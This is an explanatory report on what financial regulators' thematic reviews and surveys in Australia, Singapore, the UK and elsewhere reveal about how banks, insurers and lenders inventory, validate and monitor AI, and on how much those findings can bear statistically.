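# What regulators' thematic reviews show about how financial firms oversee AI

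## What a thematic review is and how firms are meant to oversee AI

A thematic review is a financial regulator's examination of one subject across several firms at once. Regulators usually publish the findings without naming the firms. In recent years, several regulators have reviewed how banks, insurers, lenders, financial advisers and pension funds use and control artificial intelligence (AI). *Beware the gap* (2024) reports a review by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) of 23 holders of financial services and credit licences. When ASIC asked one licensee what AI it was using, the licensee found that models were missing from its central register. Reading the licensee's policy would not have revealed this, because the policy required staff to enter every model.

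### How a review differs from other regulatory work

A regulator's supervisors examine firms and follow up what they find. In a thematic review, they usually choose a topic, frame research questions, pick a sample of firms, gather and analyse documents and data, and then tell the industry what good and bad practice looked like, according to *Tool 7*, a guide from CGAP, a financial-inclusion body housed at the World Bank. They have no fixed method, and the depth of reviews varies a great deal. When the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed complaints handling at mortgage firms in 2014, it relied mainly on self-assessment questionnaires and requests for documents. Canada's consumer finance agency spent about seven months reviewing complaints handling at banks in 2020, and it read complaint files, interviewed bank employees and commissioned research on 5,000 bank clients.

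A thematic review may start with a questionnaire, as an industry survey does, but the supervisor can then ask for the policies behind the answers and call the firm in to explain them. ASIC gathered information from 23 licensees on 624 use cases (a use case is one or more AI models applied to a particular job), read their policies, and met with 12 of them. Its follow-up questions revealed facts that a survey would have missed. Very few licensees raised the risk of algorithmic bias themselves, but when ASIC asked about it directly, more could show that they had dealt with it, and one indicated that it did not test for bias at all.

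The distinction between a review and guidance is less clear. Guidance sets out what a regulator wants firms to do and a review reports what they are doing, but regulators often put both in one document. In November 2025 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from a review of financial-crime controls and told firms and their senior managers that the examples were relevant to them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings following a multi-firm review of risk assessment processes*. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, APRA (2026), went further in a letter to industry on AI, where it followed each group of weaknesses it had seen with a list of what it expects firms to do.

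A routine examination covers many aspects of one firm, and the results normally stay between the firm and its supervisor. In 2020, Malaysia's securities regulator carried out 416 assessments of individual institutions and three thematic reviews, which covered 282 firms by CGAP's count. After one of these reviews, on anti-corruption policies, the regulator published its findings and sent supervisory letters to the firms that needed to improve significantly.

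In an enforcement action, a regulator alleges that a particular firm broke the law and seeks a penalty or remedy. ASIC kept enforcement separate from its AI review, but said it would take action where a licensee's use of AI breaches the licensee's obligations. In the review, ASIC did not test whether individual models had led to bad outcomes for customers. So when it labels something "poorer practice", it has not established that the firm broke the law or that anyone lost money.

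### The regulators

Prudential regulators work to keep financial firms sound. APRA supervises Australian banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises UK banks and insurers. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share the supervision of banks.

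Conduct regulators, such as ASIC in Australia and the FCA in the UK, protect customers and markets. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is both a conduct regulator and the country's central bank. In a letter, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, credited MAS with safeguarding "financial stability, consumer protection and market integrity".

Prudential and conduct regulators can worry about opposite errors in the same model. Suppose a bank uses AI to predict which borrowers will default. If the model underestimates defaults, the bank lends too freely and loses money, which is a prudential concern. If it overestimates defaults for some group of applicants, those people pay more or get no loan, and a conduct regulator will ask why.

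### The oversight cycle, followed through one lending model

Regulators in Australia and Singapore expect firms to follow much the same sequence of steps: record the AI they use, rate how much harm each use could do, have someone independent check it, decide what part people will play, monitor it in use, change or retire it when it no longer works, and keep the board informed. APRA's letter covers nearly all of these steps. MAS included similar expectations in its October 2026 guidelines, which firms may meet in stages ending in October 2028 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

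One lender in ASIC's review largely skipped these steps. It used a model to score each applicant's risk of default, and the score was one of the inputs it used to decide whether to lend and how much. The simplest models of this kind, logistic regressions, multiply each fact about the applicant (such as income or debt relative to income) by a weight learned from past loans, add up the results, and convert the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. This lender's model ran on another company's platform, and an internal report called it a "black box".

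The cycle begins with the AI inventory, which lists the AI a firm uses or is building and gives each item's purpose, owner and risk rating. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), MAS's study of selected banks' practices in mid-2024, found that their inventories generally also record where the bank has approved each model for use, since a model that works in one country may fail on another country's borrowers. The Australian lender could name its default model when ASIC asked, but its own report found that the documentation had "missing critical elements".

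The firm then gives the use a risk rating, a judgement of how much harm it could do, which decides how strictly the firm controls it. Most of the Singapore banks weighed the impact on the bank and its customers, the complexity of the model, and how heavily the bank relied on it. A default model that can lead to people being refused a loan scores high on impact, and a black box scores high on complexity. The lender had not rated any of its ten AI use cases, so nothing in its process flagged the default model for closer attention than, for example, a tool for sorting documents.

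Validation is a check, by people who did not build the model, that it works for its purpose and that the firm knows its limits. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the US bank agencies include in validation a test of whether the design makes sense and a comparison of the model's outputs with actual outcomes. For example, if a model gave each of a thousand past borrowers a 5% chance of default, about fifty should have defaulted. If a hundred did, the model is too optimistic. The comparison can't cover applicants the lender refused, because it never learns how they would have repaid. The Australian lender's staff had developed their model with "limited understanding" of the platform and could not explain the variables in the scorecard, problems a validator would want resolved before launch.

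The firm must also decide what role people will play in overseeing AI. "Human in the loop" means that a person checks or makes a decision that AI informs, but ASIC found licensees using the phrase for anything from a decision-maker who reads the model's output to someone who tests the model occasionally. At this lender the score was only one input, but a loan officer who cannot see why an applicant scored badly has little reason to overrule the score. ASIC cited this case as one where human oversight looked insufficient.

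Once a model is in use, the firm needs to monitor it by checking repeatedly for drift, which is a decline in accuracy as the data or the world changes. For example, a model that predicts loan defaults and was trained when interest rates were low may understate the risk once rates and repayments rise. The lender's report described its model as stable but also noted that the lender's ability to monitor it was limited, so the description gives little assurance that the model is stable.

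When monitoring reveals a problem, the firm may retire the model or adjust it, which can require new validation and approval. APRA expects someone to own each AI system from design to decommissioning. The Australian lender kept using its model for several months after the critical report, then replaced it with a simpler one whose scores it could explain. Most of the banks in MAS's review asked developers to justify a complex model before building it, and some required a simpler "challenger" model alongside it to show how much accuracy the complexity added. If the lender had made that comparison at the outset, it might have started with the simpler model.

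Last, a firm's senior leaders need to hear about all this. APRA wants boards to oversee monitoring and reporting, with clear triggers for action when AI does not operate as expected. The lender's critical report went to a senior committee, but was dated about ten months after the model went live.

### Three lines, and where model risk management came from

Financial firms commonly divide this work among three "lines". The first line is the business that takes the risk, in this case the lending team. The second is the risk and compliance teams, who challenge the business. The third is internal audit, which is independent of both. The US agencies describe internal audit's role as judging whether the firm's model controls are rigorous and whether staff have put the policies into practice. Auditors generally do not rebuild the model or repeat its validation.

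The arrangement depends on what the agencies call "effective challenge". The people who question a model need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. A validator who reports to the head of lending may have the expertise but lack the independence and standing.

Much of this comes from model risk management, the practices banks use to build, check, record and monitor quantitative models so that errors in them do limited harm. Its best-known text is *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued together on 4 April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve letter number. It replaced a May 2000 OCC bulletin on validating models, according to *OCC's expectations for banks using quantitative models*, a copy of the OCC's announcement posted on a web forum. The 2011 guidance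 made validation part of a wider set of practices, including governance, internal audit, written policies and documentation. In the announcement, the OCC defined model risk as the potential for damage when models play a material role in a bank's decisions. Mark Levonian, then the OCC's senior deputy comptroller for economics, argued that banks should treat this like other risks, by finding the sources, assessing the size and taking steps to control it. The US agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026.

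Banks therefore already had a system in place when their use of AI grew. Most of those in MAS's review started from the definitions in their model risk policies when deciding what counted as AI, and the model risk team sometimes made the final decision. Smaller lenders and advice firms may have no such team. ASIC found that its least mature licensees relied entirely on their existing general frameworks, and that any weakness in those frameworks also weakened their control of AI.

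### From fixed rules to agents

Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote. If a lender's program rejects every applicant under 18, an overseer can read, judge and test that rule. The US agencies exclude such software from their definition of a model.

A predictive model learns its rule from past data, so nobody writes the rule down, but its output is a number that the firm can later compare with what happened. Some models' rules are easier to read than others. A logistic regression has a visible weight for each input, and MAS observed that people commonly class it as both AI and ordinary statistics. A neural network may have too many interacting parts for anyone to follow. ASIC cautioned that a complex model is not inherently riskier than a simple one, because the risk depends heavily on how the model is used.

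Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content, which often can't be checked against later events. Suppose a lender uses it to summarise a call from a borrower in difficulty, and the summary is fluent but leaves out that the borrower has lost their job. Whether the borrower defaults or repays a year later won't show that the summary was wrong. Somebody has to judge the text itself, and some banks in MAS's review prepared for this by collecting test questions and comparing the AI's answers with their own experts' answers. MAS also warned that the models can make things up, and that firms lack established techniques for explaining the models' outputs.

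An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks and acts on other systems with little human direction. Agents in financial services often review documents, produce structured assessments and prepare personalised insights for customers, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). A lender might let an agent collect an applicant's bank statements, query an inconsistency and assemble the file for approval. Whoever oversees the agent would need to read the finished file and also know which systems the agent could enter and what it did there. APRA found that firms had not yet adapted their identity and access controls to non-human users such as agents.

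Regulators differ on how to treat generative AI and agents. The US agencies left both out of their 2026 guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". MAS's guidelines of the same year cover both, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what more to tell firms about agents.

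## What the reviews examined and how much their findings can bear

Much of the public evidence on how financial firms oversee AI comes from ASIC's 2024 report, MAS's 2024 paper on banks, APRA's 2026 letter and a series of surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives the results of the third survey. The two regulators published the fourth on 26 October 2026, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the main figures from that survey.

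The FCA also published two documents of its own in autumn 2026. *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice. The other, summarised in A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), covers how firms are preparing for frontier AI (the most capable models) that can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

| Source | Evidence and publication dates | Firms | How the regulator gathered evidence | What it did not test |
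|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | December 2023, with meetings in June 2024; published October 2024 | 23 licensees, chosen as likely AI users | Written answers, policies, details of use cases, 12 meetings | Outcomes for customers |
| MAS | Mid-2024; published December 2024 | Selected banks | Study of the banks' practices | How common poor practice was |
| APRA | Late 2025; published April 2026 | Selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees; no count | "Deep-dive exercise" | No results for individual models or customers |
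| Bank of England and FCA, third survey | Published November 2024 | 118 firms | Questionnaire | Whether the answers were accurate |
| Bank of England and FCA, fourth survey (DIGIT) | Closed July 2026; published October 2026 | 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full survey | Voluntary questionnaire | Whether the answers were accurate |
| A&O Shearman, on the FCA's frontier AI review | Published September 2026 | Several firms | Firms' own accounts | Whether the accounts were accurate |
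| FCA, good and poor practice | Published October 2026 | Firms the FCA dealt with in its ordinary work and its AI Lab | Examples | How common each practice was |

### ASIC's 23 licensees

ASIC selected the banking, credit, insurance and financial advice licensees it thought most likely to be using AI, based on their business models and its own intelligence. It warned that they did not represent their sectors. Even so, two of the 23 reported no relevant use of AI, and others were at an early stage.

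The review covered only AI that affected consumers, directly or indirectly. ASIC left out back-office functions, investing and trading, and models that firms use to comply with laws administered by other regulators, so a licensee with three use cases in the review could have had many more elsewhere. ASIC examined the details of every use case at licensees that had few, but only a subset at those that had many.

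The 624 use cases were spread very unevenly. Eleven licensees reported fewer than six each, while three reported more than 100 each. Those three must account for at least 303 use cases, or 49%, and would account for 80% if every other licensee reported the fewest its size band allows. ASIC's finding that 57% of use cases were less than two years old or still in development may therefore mostly reflect three firms.

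Percentages of use cases and percentages of firms can give quite different impressions. Outside suppliers had developed the models in only 30% of the use cases, but at 13 of the 23 licensees they had developed at least half the models.

Even the total of 624 use cases is approximate, and probably too low. Some larger licensees put several use cases on one line of their return, and ASIC counted each line as one unless the licensee confirmed a number.

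ASIC's chart of use cases by launch year has a different limitation. It shows 23 from 2018 and 136 from 2023, but it omits models that licensees had retired before ASIC asked. If licensees had launched the same number of models every year and retired 30% of the survivors each year, about 17% of the 2018 models would be left after five years, and the chart would show a sixfold rise even though launches had not increased. Real retirement rates may well be lower, and ASIC had other grounds for thinking that use was growing, since 14 licensees told it they planned to expand. But the chart can't establish how fast use was growing.

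To examine oversight, ASIC asked each licensee what risks it had identified for its use cases, how it reduced them and how it monitored the models, and then read the related policies. Those policies are better evidence of what a firm tells its staff to do than of what they do. About half of the licensees had updated their risk policies or procedures for AI, but ASIC could not always tell whether they applied the updates consistently.

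ASIC came closest to testing practice when a firm had to do something to answer its request, as with the licensee that found the gaps in its register. If ASIC had only asked whether the licensee kept a register, the licensee would have said yes, which would have been accurate but misleading because the register was incomplete.

ASIC then sorted the licensees by how mature their AI governance was and how much AI they used. It described the governance of the eight heavy users in its better group as mature "relative to others", so these licensees did not necessarily meet every expectation. ASIC thought even their governance could come under pressure as they used more AI.

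### Lists of weaknesses and lists of good practice

APRA looked at some of the largest institutions it supervises. Its letter doesn't state how many firms it covers or how many each finding applies to. The letter is explicitly a summary of "common weaknesses" and includes little about what the firms did well, so it gives too negative a picture of Australian banks if read as a balanced account.

Problems at the largest institutions do not necessarily mean that smaller ones are worse off. APRA says only that its observations should help entities at an earlier stage with AI. Large institutions can afford more specialists, but they also tend to have more AI to oversee. In ASIC's sample, the two licensees whose governance lagged behind their use of AI were both relatively small. Nine others had no specific AI governance but used little AI, and ASIC did not think they posed a significant risk for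 the time being.

MAS's paper, by contrast, describes good practices seen at selected banks so that other firms could learn from them. Its finding that some banks required a simpler challenger model shows that a working bank can do this, but not what the remaining banks did. If nine banks out of ten validated their models badly, a regulator could still write a long and accurate good-practice paper about the tenth.

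The FCA's collection also includes poor practice, which makes it more useful as a warning. But the examples come from the FCA's industry engagement, its supervisory work and its AI Lab, whose schemes include AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. Firms that choose to test AI with their regulator are probably better prepared than most and more willing to be observed. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI. They can do that without showing how many firms share a bad habit, but anyone judging whether oversight works would need to know that number.

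The FCA called its work on frontier AI a multi-firm review, a name it often uses for thematic reviews. But according to A&O Shearman, the publication summarises what firms reported to the FCA and introduces no new rules, guidance or expectations. On that description, it is closer to a survey than to ASIC's review, in which the regulator also read the firms' policies.

### The UK surveys

The 2024 survey had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Firms assessed themselves, judging, for instance, how material each of their AI uses was and how well they understood the technology. Some 34% claimed "complete understanding", an answer that a firm could easily choose without being sure it was true.

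The survey that followed in 2026 was voluntary and stayed open until 31 July (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). Firms that use no AI have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, so the results may overstate use. Firms that know their controls are poor may also prefer not to respond, which would make oversight look better than it is.

Of the 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. DIGIT reports the regulators' caution that the surveys differed in respondents and scope, which limits direct comparison. In 2024, 95% of insurers and 94% of international banks used AI. Together they made up 31% of the sample, so the overall figure of 75% implies that only about two thirds of the other respondents used it. If insurers and international banks had made up half the sample, the overall figure would have been about 80%, without any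 firm changing its use of AI.

It also matters which firms each percentage is based on. DIGIT's finding that 80% had deployed AI agents covers only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so it represents about 84 firms. If none of the other 91 respondents used agents, the share among all 196 would be 43%. If all of them did, it would be 89%. Neither extreme is likely, but the evidence falls well short of showing that four in five UK financial firms use AI agents.

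Some self-reported answers are more credible than others. Firms have an obvious motive to tell their regulator that they have an AI policy, and 94% of those completing the full survey said they had firmwide policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, which is easier to believe because firms have no such motive to leave a safeguard unticked. If that figure is wrong, the real share is more likely to be lower than higher.

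Surveys and reviews are also hard to compare because regulators count different things. Generative AI made up 5% of the use cases in operation in ASIC's review. In 2024, the Bank of England put foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most generative AI runs, at 17% of use cases. The gap is not a reliable measure of how adoption differed between the two countries, because ASIC's figure dates from December 2023 and excludes back-office functions. In the UK survey, operations and IT accounted for about 30% of the uses of foundation models.

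Larger surveys have the same problems. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), has the advantage of including financial authorities as well as firms, but it too relies on what participants report.

### Why the United States has no close equivalent

US bank supervisors examine how banks use models, including AI, but their findings are "confidential supervisory information". Under federal rules, an examination report belongs to the agency that wrote it, and the bank that receives it generally may not publish it or share it with outsiders. The usual defence is that banks speak more frankly to examiners when what they say stays confidential, and that news of a weakness could frighten depositors.

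The agencies also compare several banks on one subject in what they call horizontal reviews, which are similar to thematic reviews. They share the results with the banks but generally don't publish them. Confidentiality does not fully explain this, since ASIC published detailed findings without naming any licensee. US agencies could also release anonymous findings, but they have tended to publish broad commentary on risks instead. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether American banks oversee AI better or worse than Australian ones, and the lack of published failings is not evidence that American banks do it well.

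Several other bodies fill part of the gap. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on AI in financial services in May 2025. It drew on agency documents, earlier studies and interviews with regulators, firms and consumer groups. It recommended that the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, improve its guidance on model risk. The report is useful on how the agencies supervise AI, but much less so on what examiners found inside banks.

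FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, publishes an annual oversight report that draws on its examinations and now discusses generative AI. The report sets out risks and practices for firms to consider. As with MAS's paper, readers can learn what a careful firm might do but can't tell how many firms do it.

US states regulate insurance, and their regulators have surveyed insurers through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In the survey of car insurers, published in 2022, 88% of 193 companies said they were using AI or machine learning, planned to use it, or planned to explore it. That figure includes companies that had not started using it. In 2026 a group of states began piloting a common set of questions for examining insurers' AI. If the states publish what they learn, the pilot could eventually produce evidence closer to ASIC's.

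European authorities have also measured AI use, again mostly through surveys. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, reported in April 2025 on a survey of about 400 institutions, around half of which already used AI or were developing their first applications. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, reported in 2024 that half of the non-life insurers that responded to its survey used AI, compared with 24% of life insurers. These surveys are a better guide to how widely firms use AI than ASIC's review of 23 licensees, but a weaker guide to the quality of oversight, because firms don't have to support their questionnaire answers with evidence.

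### What a sample of 23 can show

ASIC judged that AI governance lagged behind AI use at two of the 23 licensees it reviewed. That is 9% of the group, but the share may not be the same among Australian licensees as a whole.

If ASIC had drawn the 23 licensees at random from a very large number, its figure of 9% would be compatible with a true share of lagging firms anywhere from about 1% to 28% (the conventional 95% confidence interval). If the true share were 28%, a sample of 23 would still contain two or fewer lagging firms about one time in forty, and if it were 1%, a sample would contain two or more about as often.

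Among the 23 licensees it reviewed, ASIC saw none that had set up specific arrangements for customers to contest outcomes involving AI. By the same calculation, the true share of licensees with such arrangements could still be as high as 15%.

These ranges account only for random sampling error. ASIC did not choose its licensees at random, and no formula corrects for that. It chose likely AI users, which will have raised the level of AI use in the sample. The effect on the quality of governance is harder to guess, because heavy users have more reason to build controls but also more ways for their AI use to outgrow them.

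A small, hand-picked sample is much better at showing that something happens than how often it happens. A single case of a licensed lender scoring borrowers for months with a model it could not explain proves that this can happen. The details of such a case, including who noticed and how long the fix took, are often more useful to someone judging oversight than a percentage would be.

Agreement between reviews makes their findings more credible, but by less than it might seem. ASIC and APRA both found weaknesses in how firms monitor models after launch, using different methods about two years apart. But both reviewed Australian banks and insurers, so some firms may have been in both samples. Regulators also read one another's reports and tend to ask similar questions. A similar finding from a regulator in Singapore or London would be more independent evidence than a second Australian one.

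### "Few", "some" and "many"

When a regulator gives no counts, readers have to infer how common a practice is from words such as "few" and "some". APRA wrote that "few entities" had continuous validation or monitoring in place to catch problems such as drift promptly. That means most did not, which is a serious finding. If APRA had written that a few entities lacked such monitoring, it would have meant that most had it. "Some" is the least informative of these words. When APRA says that some entities depended heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI, it could mean two firms or most of the sample.

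How much a finding shows also depends on what the regulator is counting. ASIC found that "in many cases" licensees monitored models against business measures and paid less attention to possible harm to consumers. A case here might be a licensee or a use case. If ASIC meant use cases, the habits of a single large firm could account for many of them, because three licensees supplied at least 49% of the total.

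Regulators also distinguish between a control that is missing and one they did not see. ASIC wrote that one licensee "did not produce" a documented process for validating, monitoring and reviewing models bought from suppliers. The licensee may have had no such process, or another department may have had one that nobody sent. Either way the licensee had a problem, because a process that staff can't find when the regulator asks for it is unlikely to be guiding their daily work. But a regulator's statement that it saw no evidence of a control does not show that the firm never had one.

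### How quickly the evidence ages

ASIC's count of use cases was ten months old when it was published and is now almost three years old. The 2026 UK survey was published less than three months after it closed. Some of that difference comes from the method. Reading policies and meeting with firms takes longer than adding up survey answers, so the most detailed evidence tends to take the longest to publish.

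The delay matters most for counts of what firms use. In December 2023 generative AI was 5% of the use cases that ASIC's licensees had in operation but 22% of those in development, so the mix was about to change. By 2026 generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that UK firms reported to the Bank of England and the FCA. The UK and Australian figures cover different kinds of use, but ASIC's 5% is no longer a reliable guide to current use.

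Findings about governance stay accurate for longer because, as ASIC observed, governance arrangements are slow to change. One licensee told ASIC that when it launched new models, it considered whether to disclose its use of AI, but it had not applied this policy to models already in use. That gap will remain until the licensee applies the policy to the older models or retires them.

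## Knowing where AI is used: inventories and their gaps

A firm can't rate, test or monitor AI it doesn't know it has. Most of the banks in MAS's 2024 review kept a formal AI inventory, and *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* describes how they set these up. MAS considered inventories critical for keeping AI within the uses a bank has approved. Suppose a bank approves a chatbot to answer employees' questions about internal policy, and a branch starts using it to answer customers' questions about loans. Unless the bank has recorded the approved use, nobody can easily tell that the branch has exceeded it.

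### What an entry holds

The banks in MAS's review generally recorded similar facts about each item. The table shows a possible entry for an imaginary tool that summarises calls from borrowers in difficulty.

| Field | Illustrative entry | Why the firm needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and approved scope | Summaries for hardship staff in Singapore; not for deciding who gets relief | To spot use beyond the approval |
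| Model type and output | Large language model; text | To choose suitable tests |
| Supplier details | Provider, model version, the connection the firm uses | To see what a supplier's change will affect |
| Dependencies | Takes transcripts from the call system; feeds the case file | To trace where an error would travel |
| Personal data | Names, account numbers, details of illness | To apply privacy controls |
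| Risk rating and approvals | High; validated in March, approved in April | To confirm that the checks took place |
| Exceptions | May run without a bias test until June | To see which rules the firm has waived |
| People | Owner, developer, validator, users | To know who must act |
| Status | In use | To separate live tools from retired ones |

The exceptions field is easy to overlook, but it lets a bank count how often it has waived the same rule for different tools. Although each waiver is a small decision, forty of them show that the rule is unworkable or that staff are avoiding it.

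Firms can struggle to fill in even basic fields. In ASIC's review, licensees did not specify the type of model for 13% of the use cases in operation, or about 63 of 488. Some withheld it as commercially sensitive, while others could not get it from their suppliers. Twelve use cases had no clear date, and some licensees preferred to report a model's last update instead of its launch, which would make a model launched in 2014 and updated in 2023 look new.

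Most of the banks MAS reviewed had built software for their inventories. A small number still used spreadsheets, which MAS considered more prone to problems such as outdated records. A few banks also used the software to control a model's progress through checkpoints, as well as to record it. A few used it to see how models depended on one another. For example, if a bank's default model and affordability check both use the same estimate of an applicant's income, an error in that estimate will affect both.

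### Models, use cases and tools

A firm building an inventory has to decide what counts as one item. It can list models, which MAS defines as methods that turn assumptions and data into estimates, decisions or recommendations. It can also list the use cases those models serve, or the tools that staff use directly, such as a chat assistant.

A lender might use one large language model to summarise complaints, draft marketing copy and look up internal policies. It might also use a document reader, a fraud detector and a default model together to decide on loans. A list of its models would have four entries, and so would a list of its use cases, but neither list could replace the other. If the supplier of the language model released a faulty update, the lender would need both lists to identify the three activities affected. It would also need a list of tools to find out which employees had access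 to the language model and could use it for something else.

The banks in MAS's review typically started by adding AI to their ordinary model inventories, with tags or extra fields to identify it. This takes little extra work because the staff and procedures already exist, but an inventory built this way can have the same gaps as the old one. One bank also built an inventory of use cases, which combined its AI model inventory with its records of data, technology and operations. The bank could then see which controls applied to each model.

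ASIFMA objected to treating "use case", "model" and "system" as interchangeable, and argued that risk comes from how a firm uses AI. By that reasoning, the use case should be the main unit of an inventory, since the same model can support both a harmless summary and a loan decision. But use cases are also the easiest unit to lump together, as larger licensees did when they put several on one line for ASIC. This can do more damage inside a firm, where a line for "marketing models" might combine seven models that set when emails are sent with one that determines who gets a discount, and the firm might then give all eight the same owner and risk rating.

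### How widely to define AI

MAS observed that even widely accepted definitions of AI leave a lot of room for argument. The OECD's definition, one of the best known, covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Some banks told MAS that uncertainty about a model's output was a common source of risk in both AI and older models, and they usually looked for it when deciding what to call AI. Some had built portals to help staff across the bank classify AI consistently.

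ASIC defined AI broadly for its review, covering both generative AI and advanced data analytics, because a badly governed model can harm consumers even if firms have used the technique for years. *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Swiss regulator FINMA, reports that some institutions defined AI narrowly to focus on risks they thought were larger or newer. FINMA checked whether their definitions were broad enough, since traditional applications can carry similar risks.

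A narrow definition also makes an inventory look more complete than it is. If a firm has 200 uses of AI under the OECD's definition but only 60 under its own, it can list those 60 and report that its inventory is complete.

Definitions written for older models can leave generative AI out of a bank's inventory. A tool that drafts letters, for example, produces no estimate and makes no decision, so a bank could reasonably conclude that it isn't a model. Most of the banks in MAS's review had extended or adapted their definitions to account for AI. The US agencies instead narrowed their definition of a model in 2026, so an American bank that lists only what meets the official definition may now list fewer systems.

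ASIFMA also favoured the OECD's broad definition, although it represents the firms that would have to do the work. It disagreed with MAS's draft mainly over how much firms should have to do once they have identified something as AI.

### One list or several

In a large firm, the model risk team, the technology department and the purchasing department may each keep their own list of where AI is used. Several lists can work if the firm can search them together. But if the same tool is recorded under the supplier's name in one list, the model's name in another and only "chat assistant" in a third, someone has to match the entries before the firm can see how much it depends on that supplier.

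ASIFMA asked MAS to accept global or regional inventories from international groups, because many parent companies develop AI centrally and already keep one list. That would avoid duplicate work, but the Singapore office would still need to know which entries concern it. ASIFMA found this unclear and asked whether AI counted as relevant to Singapore if it supported clients booked there, if staff there used it, or if it was merely part of a global platform. A group that hasn't settled this could be unable to tell MAS what AI its Singapore business uses, even if its global list is complete.

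### What regulators found when they asked

Some licensees needed extra time to list their use cases for ASIC, which suspected that some of them had no inventory or had spread their models over several registers. But ASIC also asked about risks, safeguards and monitoring for each use case, so a licensee with a good register might still have needed longer to answer.

ASIC had firmer evidence from the licensee that found gaps in its central register. That firm had a registration policy and a system to maintain the register and manage each model's life cycle, but it found failures to comply with both. Checkpoints of the kind MAS described can't stop a model that nobody has entered in the register. The firm also used its own policy's definition of a model, so it would not have counted AI outside that definition as missing. ASIC did not publish how many models the firm had left out.

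In Switzerland, FINMA found that many institutions had trouble keeping their inventories complete. Institutions often developed and used AI in many parts of the organisation, and generative AI had made applications available to everyone. FINMA drew on discussions with institutions and on its first AI-focused on-site reviews. It gave no counts, but its finding independently supports ASIC's.

MAS's account is more positive but doesn't contradict the others. MAS reported that most banks had clear policies on what to include in an inventory and who should maintain it. The Australian licensee had such a policy too. MAS did not publish any measure of how much the banks' inventories missed.

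By 2026, APRA expected firms to keep "an inventory of AI tooling and AI use cases". It did not report how many of the large institutions it had examined already had one.

### How AI stays off the list

Many firms add an inventory entry when someone buys a product or starts a project, so they can easily miss AI that arrives in some other way.

Suppliers often add AI to software that a firm already owns. Suppose a lender bought a document-management system without AI in 2022, and a routine update in 2026 adds a button that summarises files. The lender has made no new purchase and started no project, so nobody has a reason to add the system to the AI inventory. Fintech News Singapore describes this problem in its account of a risk management handbook that 24 institutions developed in a project led by MAS. FINMA also found that institutions sometimes struggled to tell whether software they had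 bought contained AI.

Some banks told MAS they were exploring surveys of suppliers' AI use and contracts that require suppliers to notify the bank or get its agreement before adding AI. ASIFMA's members complained of frequent unannounced changes by suppliers, but ASIFMA wanted the notification requirement to focus on general-purpose AI providers that a firm contracts with directly. That would leave out the supplier in the example, where the lender most needs to be told, because a firm that has signed a contract for a chatbot already knows it is using AI. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the final guidelines hold firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it. A firm may therefore have to answer for an AI feature it doesn't know about.

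Employees also bring in AI themselves. APRA found staff using enterprise AI tools outside approved controls. It commended firms for encouraging staff to experiment, but thought the experiments fit poorly with the risks the firms were willing to take. In many cases, firms relied mainly on written policy or on detecting breaches afterwards, without technical restrictions to prevent them.

A policy can forbid an employee to paste a customer's bank statements into an unapproved chatbot, and a network log may reveal the breach the next day, but by then the data has left the firm. A technical block can stop it on a work computer, but the employee can still photograph the screen and use a personal phone, where the firm has no log. A firm that blocks outside tools without offering an approved one may therefore end up knowing less about what its staff do. APRA did not report how common unapproved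 use was, and firms that rely on a written policy would have trouble telling the regulator.

Many models are older than the policy that requires firms to list them. ASIC's data include at least 84 use cases launched in 2017 or earlier that were still running in December 2023, about a fifth of the live use cases that ASIC could date. If a firm only lists new models as they come up for approval, its oldest models will stay off the list until somebody looks for them. The developers of these older models are also the most likely to have left.

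AI agents can appear and disappear before a firm updates its inventory. Suppose staff create 20 agents a week, each lasting two weeks, and the firm updates its inventory every 13 weeks. Staff create 260 agents between updates, but only 40 exist on the day of the count, so the inventory misses 220, or 85%. The firm could avoid this by having its agent platform add each new agent to the inventory automatically.

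ASIFMA was unsure whether MAS's draft required a separate inventory entry for each agent on a system, and warned that separate entries could make an inventory unmanageable. A single entry for the system would be manageable, but it would not distinguish an agent that reads public filings from one that can change customer records. Firms could keep that distinction in a shorter list by grouping agents that have the same purpose and access rights, although APRA found that firms had not yet adapted their access controls to agents.

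### Estimating what is missing

Firms often check an inventory by having managers attest that their part of it is correct. A manager can honestly do this without knowing about a new software feature or an employee's private account. ASIFMA asked MAS whether it expected firms to use attestations, automated discovery tools or both.

A better check is to compile a second list without looking at the first and see how far the two overlap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of a later catch has marks.

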